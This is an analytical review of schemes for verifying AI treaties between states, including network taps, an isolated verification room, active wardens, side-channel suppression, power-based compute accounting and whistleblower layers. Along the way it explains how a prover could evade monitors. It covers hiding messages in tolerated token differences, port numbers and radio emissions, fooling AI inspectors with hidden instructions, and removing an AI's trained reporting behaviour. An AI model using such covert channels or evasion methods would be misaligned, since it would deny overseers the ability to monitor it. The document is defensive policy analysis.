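Weeks later, the verifier picks some of the stored hashes at random, including the one for the translation. It sends them as a challenge to an isolated room in the prover's building through a data diode, a link that carries data in only one direction. A simple version has a laser only at the sending end and a light detector only at the receiving end. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) also recommends data diodes to protect AI models from theft by states.

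The prover then supplies the original traffic and the details needed to repeat the computation. The room contains at least three computer systems, one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party. Each is built around a trusted computing base, the hardware and software its owner has to trust for the result to be reliable.

Each system confirms that the data matches the hash, reassembles the request and runs the declared model again. The trusted part has to be small and simple, so it cannot run a large model. It gives the request to an ordinary AI chip but withholds the translation that the prover says the model produced, so the chip cannot fake a match. The trusted part then compares the chip's translation with the prover's.

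If they match, software checks whether the agreement permits the model and this use of it. The three systems compare their verdicts, and nothing leaves the room unless they agree. If there is no problem, the verifier might receive only the hash it asked about.

The prover fails the challenge if data is missing or does not match its hash. A different translation could mean that the prover lied about the model or that there was a technical error. If the three systems disagree, they release no verdict and the parties investigate. A dishonest system could still send the verifier one bit of information by disagreeing on purpose. Cankaya suggests agreeing in advance on how many such faults the parties will tolerate.

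Like random inspections of chips, random challenges catch large violations much more reliably than small ones. If 0.1% of the prover's records are false, 3,200 challenges have a 96% chance of including at least one false record, however much traffic there is. Cankaya also gives the example of a company with 200,000 chips that handles about 17 billion requests a day. If a secret project needed only 10,000 requests, 3,200 challenges from that day would have about a 0.2% chance of including any of them. This weakness is serious because he wants the system to detect forbidden uses of permitted models, and some of those may need few requests.

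### How one layer exposes a failure in another

The table shows how the design is meant to expose cheating by either side.

| Attempt to cheat | What should expose it |
|---|---|
| The verifier's tap sends out secrets along with the hashes | The prover's copy of everything the tap sends |
| The prover's relay drops or changes hashes | The copy that returns to the tap |
| The prover runs a cable around the tap | Guards, inspections and unexplained use of the chips |
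| The prover hides a transmitter in a server | Radio and sound sensors, and inspectors who open servers |
| One system in the isolated room gives a false verdict | The other two systems |
| An inspector secretly works for one side | Teammates from other organisations |

To defeat a tap, the prover would need to make it send believable false hashes and later produce data to match them. Switching the tap off would not help, because the verifier would notice that the hashes had stopped.

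A cable around the tap is harder to notice, because the hashes would look normal. But the secret job still takes up the chips' time. Re-running a sample of the declared jobs shows how much computing they needed, and the verifier can compare this with what the chips could have done. This check is much stronger for busy clusters. If declared jobs use 95% of a cluster's capacity, there is little room for a secret one, but if they use 60%, the prover can say that the rest was idle, which may well be true.

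The cross-check in the isolated room is the most convincing part of the design. The verifier's own system has to agree before any verdict leaves the room, so a prover that bribes the third party still cannot get a false approval. The main danger is a flaw that all three systems share. Cankaya wants the systems to use independently sourced parts and little common code, but also to reproduce the same computation exactly, which may tempt their builders to reuse the same software.

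### The gateway design and its costs

In April 2026, Cankaya and colleagues first published a more detailed design for taps at the edge of a data centre. Their Secure Gateway Device combines a tap with an active warden, which rewrites traffic to remove hidden messages.

Besides its content, every packet carries delivery information, some of which the sender can choose freely. For example, a computer that opens a connection picks a port number. Choosing 5000 or 5001 can signal a zero or a one, and at 1,000 connections a second this adds up to about 10 megabytes a day. The warden replaces such numbers with random ones. It also releases packets on a fixed schedule, so the gaps between them cannot carry a message.

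If either side alone chose the random numbers, it could hide messages in them, so the two sides use a coin-flip protocol. Each commits to a secret number, both reveal their numbers, and the device combines them. The result is random as long as at least one side chose its number randomly.

As of June 2026, the gateway existed only as a design and a Python simulation that handled about 39 megabits a second. The paper estimates that 100,000 AI chips answering requests at full speed would send out about 40 gigabytes a second, roughly 8,000 times what the simulation handled. Dedicated hardware should be far faster. Other researchers have built a warden that handles 100 gigabits a second, but everyone must trust whoever runs it. Nobody has shown that the version for two sides that distrust each other can work at that speed.

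Storing a year of this traffic would take about 1,260 petabytes. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the hard drives alone would cost €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre. Their estimate assumes very wasteful storage, so the real cost could be much lower. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

The taps themselves would also be cheap. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya estimates that the parts for a 200,000-chip data centre would cost $885,000, even if traffic were 100 times heavier than he expects. That is about 0.01% of the cost of Colossus 1, an xAI data centre of that size. The estimate leaves out guards and physical security, which may well cost more than the taps.

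### Secrets inside ordinary answers

The largest leak that Cankaya and colleagues found is in the AI's answers. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different result. Occasionally this changes which word the model picks. If the verifier tolerates such differences when it re-runs a request, the prover can choose among the tolerated words to encode a hidden message.

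Each token could carry about 0.1 bits this way. At that rate, 200,000 chips each producing 2,000 tokens a second could leak 40 megabits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte AI model in under three days. This is a worst case in which the chips are fully busy and the prover controls every answer. Faked hardware failures would leak far less, about one kilobit a day.

The best remedy is to reproduce each answer exactly, so the verifier does not need to tolerate any differences. This requires the prover to record the type of chip, the software versions, how it divided the work between chips and how many requests it processed together. Cankaya has demonstrated exact reproduction with a small language model, and the Chinese company DeepSeek has published software that gives the same answer every time.

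The gateway does much less to control incoming information. Users can type anything, so a prover could hide instructions for a secret job in ordinary-looking requests. The gateway then has to stop the results from leaving, which is hard if they are short. For example, a secret job might test thousands of weapon designs and report only the number of the best one.

### Hidden links out of the building

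Taps are useless if data can leave another way. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) surveys other routes, including radio waves, power cables, sound in metal and electrical signals in cooling water. In one experiment, researchers used radio emissions from ordinary memory chips to send 100,000 bits a second through a 15-centimetre concrete wall. The survey makes Cankaya's note on network taps, last updated a month earlier, look too optimistic about such emissions. The note estimated their rate at about 1,000 bits a second at three metres and called the risk negligible with rudimentary defences.

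MIRI proposes enclosing groups of server racks in sheet metal, filtering their power cables and filling the space with radio noise. The verifier generates the noise, so its sensors can subtract it and detect hidden signals. Inspectors would look for transmitters, and a plate of tempered glass under each rack would shatter if someone drilled up from a tunnel. The parts would cost an estimated $35,000 to $150,000 for eight racks, or about 0.1–0.5% of the racks' price. Guards and inspections would cost extra, and taking apart ten racks in a thorough search could destroy tens of millions of dollars' worth of hardware.

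The aim is to limit hidden links to a few kilobits a second, because blocking them completely would be much harder. At 5 kilobits a second, copying out a model with 70 billion parameters would take more than three years. But at 16 bits per token, the same link could carry about 27 million tokens of text a day, the equivalent of hundreds of books. The limit would prevent the theft of a large model, but not the secret use of one to write attack software or military plans. MIRI is right that other defences have to cover such secret use.

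The survey took three weeks, and its confidence that the defence would work is based on judgement, not testing. MIRI expects governments would want to build a prototype and have a red team attack it first.

### Traffic that never reaches a tap

A tap at the edge of the data centre captures requests and answers but not the data that chips exchange with each other. A secret training run could therefore go on inside, and the edge taps might reveal it only when instructions went in or results came out.

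The verifier could also add taps inside the data centre. Cankaya estimates that taps on the links to data storage would add about 0.3–0.5% to the data centre's cost and could show when someone loads an undeclared model. Taps on the links between AI chips would add about 0.2–1.5%, but those links carry so much traffic that the taps could probably record only random samples.

Even then, optical splitters can't tap the copper cables that connect the chips inside many racks, and racks are getting larger. In April 2026, Cankaya wrote that Nvidia's planned NVL576 could train what was then a frontier model in a single rack. Tapping the copper would probably require help from the makers of the networking chips, whom a rival state has little reason to trust.

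Memory checks could partly fill this gap. The verifier fills a machine's memory with random data, then asks for randomly chosen pieces of it within a strict time limit. If the machine answers correctly and quickly enough, it has no room left for a hidden model. Filling the memory of a group of racks would take tens of minutes, and filling their drives hours, so the verifier could do this only occasionally. The engineering company Amodo Design has begun experiments. But a machine could pass by fetching the data from a neighbouring machine, and to Cankaya's knowledge nobody has shown that a check over the network can detect this.

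Confidential computing could make the taps less useful. It can hide encryption keys even from the operator, so the prover might be unable to decrypt its own traffic when the verifier asks. Parties that wanted both protections would need to agree in advance how the isolated room gets the keys.

### One guard force behind most of the layers

The design removes the need for a chip that both sides trust, but it makes guards and inspectors more important. If the prover's technicians got into the server hall unobserved for one night, they could run a fibre around a tap, replace a radio sensor with a dummy and hide extra drives in a server. They could also tamper with the verifier's computer in the isolated room, which is in the prover's building. This one security failure could therefore weaken all four layers of protection (the taps, sensors, memory checks and isolated room).

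Some of the evidence would survive. The verifier already has the hashes from earlier months, so the technicians cannot rewrite the record of what crossed the taps before that night. The verifier could also re-run old requests on a replacement computer. But the old hashes would contain no information about traffic that went through a new cable.

Cankaya proposes inspection teams whose members come from different backgrounds and watch each other. This makes bribery harder, but it helps little if the prover's government also controls the locks, the power supply and the road to the building. As with the cameras that guard attestation, footage and sensor alarms should leave the building immediately, over a link that the prover can inspect but not interrupt without being noticed. Cankaya lists how to build an alarm link that a state cannot defeat as an open question.

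A reader who commented on the version Cankaya posted online raised a more basic problem. The reader argued that the system doesn't need mutually trusted chips but does need mutually trusted chip tracking, because a state could do its forbidden work in a data centre the verifier doesn't know about. Cankaya agreed, but considers this a separate and mostly political problem.

Another reader asked about training spread over several data centres, where the links between buildings are long and hard to guard. Cankaya replied that the verifier could treat each site separately and randomly sample the traffic between sites. He also expects the next generation of very large data centres to make such training unnecessary.

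### Honest faults that look like cheating

Cankaya and colleagues extrapolate from Meta's hardware failures while training Llama 3 and estimate that 200,000 chips would have about 96 unexpected failures a day. Most will be accidental, but each could interrupt an answer or leave a gap in the records, and the verifier cannot tell from the gap alone whether someone caused it on purpose.

Re-running requests could add more false alarms. One reader objected that exact reproduction needs every piece of software to behave identically, so a routine update could break it without anyone noticing. Companies might then move serious work to unmonitored chips. Cankaya answered that common software for running models already gives identical results under fixed conditions, which he had confirmed in his own tests. The reader accepted this for answering requests but not for training, where each step depends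 on the ones before it.

For now, Cankaya would start by monitoring requests and answers, and would audit new models after training. That order is reasonable, but it applies the weaker check to training, which many proposed agreements would limit.

Deciding whether a request is forbidden is harder still. A model can be checked against an approved list, but somebody has to judge whether a question about a virus comes from a doctor or a weapons programme. Cankaya suggests AI inspectors that read the data inside the isolated room and return only a short verdict. The prover could try to fool them with instructions hidden in the text. The inspectors will also make mistakes of their own, and two readers warned that a prover could exploit these. If false alarms are common enough, the verifier will learn to ignore alarms, and real cheating can go unnoticed.

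This is the strongest criticism of the proposal, because adding more detectors doesn't help if nobody trusts their results. The advance testing that Cankaya recommends could help. For example, the parties could run the system for several months on work both sides know to be innocent, set a normal rate for each type of fault, and then inspect any site that exceeds it.

### Which parts exist and which remain untested

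Several components are ordinary products, including optical splitters, commercial taps and the reprogrammable chips that would compute the hashes. The isolated room has a precedent in the information barriers that researchers developed for nuclear warheads. Other components have only been proposed. When Cankaya wrote his working paper, nobody had built an active warden in fixed circuits, which a treaty would probably require, and he left open how to install and power the taps securely.

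Zero-knowledge proofs may eventually make the isolated room unnecessary. They let the prover show mathematically that a computation was correct without revealing the data. In published tests, a proof for a 13-billion-parameter model took about 13 minutes on a single older AI chip. At that speed, a company with 200,000 chips could use 100 of them to produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If all were valid, the verifier could be 95% confident that fewer than 0.03% of that day's requests broke the rule being checked. For a model 100 times larger, Cankaya expects each proof to take about ten times as long. The proofs also do not yet exactly reproduce the rounding of real AI chips, so small differences could still hide a message.

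A cheaper option is to limit how fast groups of chips can communicate, since large-scale training usually needs much faster links than answering requests. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports experiments on AI chips where such limits distinguished training from answering requests. This is less ambitious than recording all the traffic, because it cannot show what a model is used for. But it already has experimental support, so governments could try it while engineers develop the taps.

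Cankaya and colleagues propose starting with one AI server, one gateway and one verification server. They argue that this would represent a full data centre fairly well, because scaling up mostly means adding more of the same equipment. That is plausible for hashing speed and re-run accuracy, but much less so for physical security, since a team that can watch one server and a handful of cables may not notice one extra fibre among many thousands. The red team should therefore also get a trial in a working data centre.

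## Six layers of verification for an international agreement

Network taps cannot reveal a data centre that the verifier doesn't know about, and somebody has to guard the taps. In a July 2025 RAND working paper, Baker and colleagues include taps as one of six layers for verifying an agreement between states. They argue that each layer could, in principle, verify the agreement on its own, and that the six are "largely independent".

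### Four subgoals and six layers

The scheme covers AI work that occupies thousands of high-end chips for several months. States might agree, for example, to test every new frontier model for its ability to help someone build weapons of mass destruction, and to withhold any model that fails. Companies would confidentially declare their large clusters and what they ran on them.

A company could then cheat in four ways, and the scheme has a subgoal for ruling out each:

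- It could make a false declaration, for example by handing over a weaker model than the one it trained.
- It could declare its work truthfully and hope nobody notices that the work breaks the rules.
- It could run a secret job on a declared cluster.
- It could use a cluster that it never declared.

Baker and colleagues developed these subgoals from the IAEA's distinction between correct and complete declarations. A set of similar methods counts as a layer only if it covers all four subgoals. Security cameras don't qualify, because they can show that nobody touched a chip but not what the chip computed. The table shows how each layer would meet each subgoal, and asterisks mark the weakest cells.

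| Layer | Declarations are accurate | Declared work follows the rules | No hidden work in declared clusters | No hidden clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip security features | Signed workload reports | Tests in a trusted execution environment | Signed reports that cover every job | Chips that refuse forbidden work* |
| Network taps | Comparing traffic with the declared job | Tests on separate, trusted chips | Looking for traffic that no declared job explains | Tracking chips from factory to destruction* |
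| Analog sensors | Re-running samples of the work | Tests on separate, trusted chips | Comparing power use with declared work | Servers that refuse forbidden work* |
| Whistleblowers | Reports from AI engineers* | Reports from AI engineers and testers | Reports from engineers and cluster staff* | Reports from builders, suppliers and finance staff |
| Interviews | Questions to the same engineers* | Questions to the same engineers and testers | Questions to the same engineers and cluster staff* | Questions to the same builders, suppliers and finance staff |
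| National intelligence | Informants, intercepted messages and hacking* | The same methods* | The same methods* | The same methods |

The technical layers are weakest against hidden clusters. Chips and servers that block forbidden work need hardware that even a state cannot tamper with, and no such hardware exists yet. Tracking has to account for chips sold before it began. People are better placed to expose a hidden cluster, because building one involves construction crews, suppliers and accountants. They are less likely to expose cheating inside a known cluster, which may involve only a few engineers. The technical and human layers therefore partly make up for each other's weaknesses, but only some of the six layers give strong protection against any one kind of cheating.

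Baker and colleagues based the scheme on a literature review and 18 interviews with experts in fields such as computer security, hardware and international relations. They looked for ways to defeat each method, improved its design and looked again. They could include a method in a layer if it at least plausibly met their standards. The interviewees then looked for mistakes and omissions.

This process can find obvious flaws in a design, but nobody has built the six layers and tested them as a system, so it cannot show how often a layer would catch a state determined to cheat or whether two layers would fail together. Many of the security experts also said the scenario differed from the threats they usually study. They can normally trust at least one of the chip designer, the manufacturer, the cloud company and the user, but a government could direct all four to work against the verifier.

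### Accounting for chips by their power use

Analog sensors measure physical quantities such as electric power, temperature and electromagnetic emissions. In compute accounting, the verifier uses these measurements to estimate how much work the chips did, then subtracts the declared work. A large remainder could come from a secret job. The sensors could be electricity meters on each server's power supply, which existing data centres could add.

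Power use does not translate directly into computation, because a chip may run at anywhere from less than 1% to about 90% of its theoretical speed, depending on the job, the hardware and the software. Baker and colleagues suggest three ways to deal with this problem.

The simplest method is to measure how long the chips were active and assume that the company used them efficiently. Suppose a cluster has 10,000 chips, each with a theoretical speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and the company declares work that averaged 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. This work needs all 10,000 chips if they run at 40% of theoretical speed, but only 8,000 if they run at 50%.

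If the verifier assumes 40% efficiency but the company has secretly reached 50%, the company has 2,000 chips to spare. Those chips could perform 10²⁴ operations, the strict threshold in MIRI's proposed treaty, in less than 12 days. If the verifier instead assumes 50% and an honest company manages only 40%, the company cannot account for 2,000 of its chips. Baker and colleagues suggest helping companies reach the assumed efficiency. That would reduce false alarms and lower the companies' power bills, but it could also mean giving technology to a rival.

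A second method converts the energy the chips used into a number of operations. The conversion depends on the type of calculation, how often the chip reads its memory, its clock speed and its temperature. The weather also has a small effect. When Meta trained Llama 3, training speed varied by 1–2% with the time of day. Chips also often repeat calculations during training to avoid storing the results, so an honestly reported run can use more operations than the finished model seems to require. The verifier could forbid these repeats, but training would become much less efficient. Answering requests normally involves no repeats, so the method suits it better.

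A company could also exploit power readings that fit more than one job. Suppose that, for the same energy, server X can do 100 units of job A or 200 of job B, while server Y can do 200 of A or 100 of B. The company claims that X ran A and Y ran B, and shows 100 units of each. In fact, it swapped the jobs, produced 200 units of each, and kept half of them secret. The verifier could prevent this by requiring companies to assign jobs to servers in a roughly efficient way.

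The third method checks whether the pattern of power use over time fits the declared job. This complements the first method, because a trick that makes a job more efficient may also change its pattern. However, Baker and colleagues leave open whether a company could produce the same pattern with fewer chips.

All three methods have margins of error, which matter more as clusters grow. A 5% error could hide 500 chips in a cluster of 10,000, but 10,000 chips in a cluster of 200,000, which is easily enough for large-scale work. Measuring each chip would reduce the error but could require millions of sensors and changes to the servers. One meter per rack is cheaper but also measures other equipment's power use. Baker and colleagues therefore think these sensors are best suited to the early years of an agreement, before better algorithms make it possible to do serious harm with a small amount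 of undeclared computing.

The sensors also cannot detect whether the declared work is genuine. If a company pads its declarations with work it never did, they will still match the sensor readings. The verifier therefore has to re-run samples of the declared work. For training, the verifier uses trusted chips to repeat the steps between two neighbouring snapshots of the model. A company could cheat by submitting code that ignores the training data and copies prepared values into the model. Random starting values and a random order for the data would make this harder, but researchers have tested these defences only in limited experiments.

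### A whistleblower programme between rival states

A reward for reporting smugglers works only if the government wants the reports. Under a treaty, the government itself may be cheating, and it can watch its employees on camera or plant spying software on their computers, so encrypted messages offer them little protection.

Baker and colleagues propose that the agreement require each state to send relevant employees regularly to a nearby office that the verifier secures. All of these employees go, and every visit lasts the same amount of time, so a visit does not identify a whistleblower.

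At the office, employees could check what their employer has declared about their own work. The company would load the declaration, which might include training code and a list of which projects used which chips, onto a computer. A representative of each side would supervise, but neither could see the screen. An engineer who knew that the cluster had trained a different model could tell the verifier privately. The verifier would keep only a hash of the declaration, to confirm that the company had declared the same thing elsewhere. The parties would also agree on permitted questions, so that employees could tell their employer if the verifier was trying to learn trade secrets.

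Choosing whom to invite is harder. The chip manufacturer TSMC and Amazon's cloud business each have around 100,000 employees, so the verifier could see only those in the most relevant jobs. A cheating state could leave out its accomplices or send impostors. The verifier could check people's publications and social media, and test whether they have the knowledge their job requires.

Specialists who can break chip security are a smaller group. One interviewee estimated that the United States has 100–200 hardware security researchers, and another estimated that Europe has 200 or more. A verifier might be able to offer most of them a chance to report. But these estimates came from academics, and a state could use specialists from its own intelligence agencies, whom outsiders may not know about.

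Informants also need a reason to take the risk. Baker and colleagues suggest paying rewards only after independent evidence confirms a report, which would discourage false accusations. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* proposes asylum for the whistleblower's family and suggests that national leaders publicly tell everyone to report secret projects, even ones that a superior has ordered. The precedent is a 1973 directive in which the CIA's director told all employees to report activities outside the agency's charter. A leader who intends to cheat could give the same instruction insincerely, but employees could still cite it in their defence.

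Asylum is probably the most important of these incentives and the hardest to provide. An engineer may be able to speak safely in the verifier's office but then have to go home to a country whose government suspects her and will not let her parents leave.

### Interviews and intelligence

Interviews can catch people who don't intend to report anything. Inspectors could question several engineers separately about the same week and compare their answers. If one says a cluster was down for repairs and another describes a busy week, the inspectors have a discrepancy to investigate. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors the right to interview staff at the facilities they visit.

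*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests that an interviewee's own government might oversee the interview to prevent misconduct. This would protect the interviewee from an abusive inspector but would also let a cheating government hear every answer. The private office visits are therefore better for obtaining deliberate reports.

More reliable lie detection would make interviews much stronger. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* lists research on it as an option but acknowledges that scientists have not established that polygraphs are reliable for screening. Baker and colleagues advise against developing it because governments could abuse it. Their caution is sensible, since governments could use the same technology to expose dissidents.

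National intelligence agencies can work without the prover's permission, and the IAEA has often learned of violations from them. Arms control treaties from SALT I to New START allowed each side to use its own technical means, such as satellites, to verify compliance, and forbade interference with those means. States without strong intelligence agencies could rely on the United States and China to watch each other, because each would have its own reasons to watch closely.

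Secret AI work leaves fewer traces than a weapons programme, and some research needs few chips. Intelligence agencies may also refuse to publish evidence that would reveal a source, which makes it hard to convince other governments. An inspection could produce evidence that everyone can see. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member state can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which has no right to refuse. No state has used this power, so a treaty on AI would need inspections that governments are willing to request.

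### Tampering and accomplices

Baker and colleagues argue that the layers that rely on people also make the technical layers harder to defeat. To plant a backdoor in a chip, for example, a state would need people to design it and get it into production. An interviewee with manufacturing experience said that many people at the manufacturer would normally know about a change to an existing chip's design, because it requires several approvals and leaves a paper trail. Any of them could report it, even without knowing anything about the AI project.

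The argument is convincing for supply chain attacks but weaker for cheap attacks on a single machine, because it depends on how many people know they are helping to break the agreement. Forging attestations with TEE.fail, for example, might take only one technician and one manager. Hiding months of training on thousands of chips would involve more people, but many of them might believe the work was permitted.

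### How independent the six layers are

Several of the layers could fail for the same reason.

| Common failure | Layers it weakens |
|---|---|
| The state uses a small, loyal team | Whistleblowers, interviews and informants for foreign intelligence |
| Guards let technicians into the data centre unobserved | Chip features, taps and sensors |
| Someone compromises the trusted chips that run the tests | Taps and sensors |
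| The list of existing chips is incomplete | Chip features, taps and sensors |
| The rule or safety test is badly designed | All six |

The last row is easy to overlook. If a dangerous model passes the agreed test, the chips will correctly certify the result, the sensors will detect nothing unusual, and honest employees will have no violation to report. Baker and colleagues treat writing good rules as a separate, unsolved problem.

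The more fundamental problem is that the prover's government may control most of what the layers rely on. It can give orders to the developer, the data centre's owner, the power company and the police, and decide who gets a passport.

If each of the six layers had an independent 50% chance of exposing a violation, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 98%. If the three technical layers always succeeded or failed together, and so did the three that rely on people, the chance would be only 75%, even with the two groups independent of each other. The real degree of dependence is probably somewhere between these two cases. Intelligence that another country collects from outside, such as satellite images and intercepted messages, is the best candidate for an independent layer, because the prover controls neither the equipment nor the people who operate it.

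Verification may still be possible under state control. *Local detours on a narrow path*, an essay on how AI treaties might fail, says that Chinese regulators can lack the independence or power to enforce even national law, but that the IAEA still carries out inspections there alongside two agencies in ministries led by the Communist Party. It argues that competence, transparency and oversight can partly make up for a lack of independence. For AI, this would require at least some equipment and staff that the host government does not control.

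### Fewer human witnesses

To show how many people might expose a violation, Baker and colleagues counted the contributors that developers listed for three models: 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google DeepMind's Gemini. The lists probably omit others who could notice a violation, such as maintenance staff and suppliers.

Suppose everyone who knows about a violation has an independent 1% chance of reporting it. With 287 people, the chance of at least one report is about 94%. With 20 people, it is 18%. If the state also chooses those 20 for their loyalty and cuts each one's chance of reporting to 0.1%, the chance of at least one report falls to 2%.

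All three models date from 2023 and 2024, and AI has since taken over much of the work. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, noted in 2026 that AI models can increasingly automate the development of their successors, and that one leading developer says this is already happening. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, from June 2026, found that humans still had an important role, but it expects AI to do a substantial share of the research, perhaps all of it, by the time an agreement takes effect. The old contributor lists are therefore a poor guide to how many people a secret project would need.

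Automation removes more witnesses to some violations than to others. A hidden data centre still needs builders, electricians and suppliers, but a false declaration or a secret job in a known cluster may need only a few people to instruct the AI systems. Human witnesses were already least likely to expose these last two violations.

The remaining employees may be more willing to speak out. The Institute for Progress (IFP) reports that over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter in July 2026 asking the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. But signing a public letter with a thousand colleagues is much safer than reporting one's own government, so the letter is weak evidence of how many would become whistleblowers.

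Baker and colleagues suggest requiring developers to train AI systems that work as engineers to refuse forbidden work and report it. A state could remove this behaviour, but the people who removed it would then know about the violation. AI could also replace some human inspectors, which would let the parties wipe an inspector's memory after it reads confidential code. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* adds that monitoring AI systems closely raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people closely.

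Human employees have different consciences, friends and fears, so one may speak when the others stay silent. Copies of one model lack this independence, and if a state finds a way to stop one copy from reporting, the same method will probably work on all of them. Copies are also easy to make and hard to find, especially if the model is small enough to run on consumer hardware.

### Three other assessments

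*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions: developers can spread training over many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, algorithms improve quickly, and a treaty may have to cover even secret military uses. It still concludes that states could verify compliance with rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort.

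The paper proposes two technical schemes, one based on confidential computing and the other on new hardware in the network, and suggests running both so that neither side has to rely on a single technology. However, both schemes send their evidence to the same kind of neutral data centre, which the parties would build and guard together. If both schemes used the same centre, one successful attack on it could defeat both.

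Harack and colleagues are also less confident in checks that rely on personnel. They regard these as quick to set up and politically useful, but less suitable as an independent part that an agreement depends on. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that the effectiveness of these checks is unclear, but count them as three of the six layers. Harack and colleagues' view is more convincing, given how quickly automation is reducing the number of witnesses.

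*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* nevertheless says that whistleblowers and intelligence would probably be the most effective ways to find covert projects. These views are compatible, because the best available method may still not be good enough. The paper examines how to verify the research limits in a draft agreement by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), under which a coalition led by the United States and China would halt progress towards superintelligence. The paper describes secret data centres as the hardest problem, and those used for research are harder to find because research can require few chips. One study it cites found that developers had needed fewer than the equivalent of eight H100 chips for about half of the new algorithms in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Baker and colleagues designed their scheme to find thousands of chips, not to catch such small experiments.

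The agreement among these works is weaker evidence than it may seem, because their authors overlap. Miles Brundage co-wrote both the RAND paper and the Oxford report, and Aaron Scher, who wrote the June 2026 paper, co-wrote the Oxford report and the draft agreement. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), a group of Chinese and Western authors, offer a fresh perspective in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, which the Safe AI Forum published in November. They describe three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. They are cautious about timing, saying that the mechanisms vary in maturity and that practical arrangements need more research, testing and discussion with governments and industry.

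Other Chinese researchers are interested in technical verification. Dong's *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by a research centre at Tsinghua University, calls for tamper-evident records of which model ran and what it did, and for safety tests that third parties can repeat. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, by Amodo, a British engineering company that works on verification technology, recommends combining technical schemes with intelligence, whistleblowers and audits. The basic idea of layering therefore has support beyond the RAND paper, but nobody has tested this particular combination.

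### What the United States and China have agreed

The US and Chinese governments have agreed to talk about AI and have stated some shared principles, but they have not announced any verification. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) describes a November 2024 agreement on the use of AI in nuclear command and control. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes new talks on AI safety as one of the main results of the May 2026 summit between Presidents Trump and Xi in Beijing.

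In September 2026, the governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the relevant passages from both governments' statements, and neither passage mentions verification. The statements even use different names for AI, which the White House now calls "super intelligence".

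The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The US treasury secretary said they agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that, more than a week later, neither side had explained how this would work.

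An incident channel can be useful without verification, because both sides benefit from preventing a misunderstanding. The military commitment needs verification, because a state might gain an advantage by quietly breaking it, but it would be one of the hardest commitments to check. An officer who approves every recommendation within a second is still technically involved, and no army will let a rival inspect its weapons' software. Harack and colleagues rate the verifiability of rules on AI weapons as "very limited" today and still "limited" after five years of serious work. Their rating for rules on data centres goes from "no" to "yes" over the same period.

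Data centres are therefore a better place to start. IFP recommends that the United States use the dialogue with China to prepare verification measures and develop joint guidelines for managing rapid gains in AI capabilities. But Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, describe continuing mistrust and accusations of AI theft, which make both sides unlikely to open their most advanced clusters to each other soon.

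A small joint experiment would be easier to accept. Each country could install the same power meters on a civilian cluster that runs only publicly available models, then let the other country's experts try to hide a job from the meters. Neither side would have to reveal a valuable secret, and both would get the first real measure of how much work the meters miss.
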